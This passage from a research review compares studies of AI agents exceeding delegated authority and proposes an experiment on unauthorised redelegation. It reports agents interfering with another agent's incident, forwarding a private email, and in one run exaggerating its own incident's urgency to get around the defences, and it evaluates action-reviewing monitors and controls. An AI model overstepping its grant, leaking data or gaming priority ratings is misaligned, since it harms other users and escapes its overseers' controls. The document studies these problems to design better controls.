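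DelegateGuard blocked no legitimate action when the grant was correct, but comparing this result with that of Bounded Agents is unfair to Bounded Agents, because each DelegateGuard workflow had only one legitimate destination and the test grant already included it. In ordinary work, a person or program has to predict what an agent will need, and Tran-Truong and colleagues' own experiment with faulty grants shows how easily a wrong prediction stops the work.

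A defence can improve results. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues ran 24 pairs of office tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a program that checked each action before it took effect. With the program, forbidden actions fell from 21 to none, and satisfactory results rose from 9 to 21. Results improved partly because the benchmark gives no credit for a task if the agent also makes certain unwanted changes. In one case, both versions created the right calendar entry, but the unprotected agent also forwarded a private email. In an exploratory test with another model, the same kind of control reduced the number of satisfactory results.

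Kanchi tested two defences in a revised version of the incident queue, where both agents could meet their deadlines. The first was a fixed rule against touching the other agent's incident, and the second was a model that reviewed each action. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 24 and 14. Each defence stopped all the interference and left at most one missed deadline per model. The reviewing model wrongly blocked no actions, under a definition of wrongful blocking that Kanchi had fixed in advance.

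The one missed deadline happened because an agent exaggerated the urgency rating of its own incident. The agent was allowed to change that rating, so neither defence stopped it. A rule about handoffs would similarly miss it if B told Mara that C was an ordinary translation program.

### Why the results don't add up to a rate of unauthorised redelegation

The percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. AuthorizationBench's 19.2% comes from a broad set of tasks based on real incidents, while Kanchi's 52 out of 52 comes from a situation built to make interference attractive. The attack figures for DelegateGuard and Bounded Agents show what happens after an attacker has reached the agent, not how often attackers reach one. A rate per run also doesn't give the share of handoffs that are unauthorised.

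To isolate the effect of the right to redelegate, a study would need a model that chooses its own actions, another agent it could delegate to, and a grant of authority whose redelegation terms are the only thing that varies. The table compares the studies on these points.

| Study | Who chose the actions? | Could an agent bring in another? | Did the right to do so vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Models | Not part of the measure | No |
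| Kanchi | Models | No; each agent had its own task | No |
| Zhang, Lyu and colleagues | Models, within chains set by the researchers | No | No |
| Donno and colleagues | Scripts | In one scripted condition | No; one route was permitted |
| Tran-Truong and colleagues | Scripts and models | Yes, by requesting a further grant | Only in a test of faulty grants |
| Muruaga | Scripts for the chains, models for other tasks | In the scripts | Only through scripted limits |

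AuthorizationBench and Kanchi's experiment give some evidence of how agents behave, but neither includes handoffs. Most handoffs in the defence studies are scripted. Scripted handoffs work for testing whether a program enforces its rules, because the program should refuse a forbidden handoff whatever led the agent to propose it. They can't show whether agents would propose forbidden handoffs without a script.

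All six studies used simulated settings, and some were very small. The NTNU prototype had four parties on one route, and several of Kanchi's comparisons had ten runs per condition. Kanchi also discloses that the software deleted partial logs from 50 crashed runs, which may have hidden some violations.

DelegateGuard, Bounded Agents, the NTNU prototype and the controls in *Deny Without Disabling* were all tested by their own designers. Several of the designers published failures, but an outside team would probably think of attacks that they didn't. AuthorizationBench has a related weakness, because two of the models it tested had helped to write the tasks. This gave them no obvious advantage, since one had the lowest rate of any configuration and the other had the highest.

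### An experiment on the right to redelegate

A direct test could use Mara's job and change only one sentence of the grant between runs. In every run, agent A would get the same invoices, tools and deadline, and a working way to start B or message C. It would also be able to finish the job alone, so obeying a ban wouldn't mean failing the task.

| Condition | Sentence in the grant | Meaning of a handoff |
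|---|---|---|
| Allowed | "You may give drafting and translation to other agents." | Authorised, if it stays within those limits |
| Forbidden | "Do this yourself and don't involve other agents." | Unauthorised |
| Not mentioned | A sentence of similar length about something else, such as the date format | Depends on the default rule |

The software would allow and log every handoff, as AuthorizationBench does with its listed actions. The main measure would be the share of runs in which A hands over any part of the job.

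Suppose A redelegates in 60% of runs when the grant allows it, 6% when the grant forbids it and 55% when the grant doesn't mention it. The 6% would be the rate of unauthorised redelegation under an explicit ban, and the 55% would show that A treats silence almost like permission. The experimenter needs the "allowed" condition to interpret the other two. If A redelegated in only 7% of runs when allowed to, the 6% under a ban would mostly reflect how seldom A redelegates that job at all, and the experimenter would need a longer or harder one.

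Kanchi's results suggest repeating all three conditions with and without B and C on a visible list of helpers. Comparing a relaxed deadline with a tight one would also be useful, since ordinary pressure had a larger effect than attacks in AuthorizationBench. The experimenter should report copies of A separately from other agents, since the status of copies is disputed. The log would have to include message text, because A could get C's help by pasting the letter into a message without formally assigning anything.

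An experimenter would need about 435 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating one job 435 times wouldn't provide independent runs, because a model may make the same choice each time. The experiment would need many different jobs, each appearing in all three conditions.

The same set-up could test controls on redelegation. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues give a control credit only when it both stops the forbidden use and allows the permitted one. One filter they tested withheld the forbidden information in about 88% of runs but never met both requirements. A control on redelegation should likewise get credit for a job only if it stops A's handoff to B under the ban and allows the identical handoff when Mara has permitted it, so that a program that blocks every handoff scores zero.
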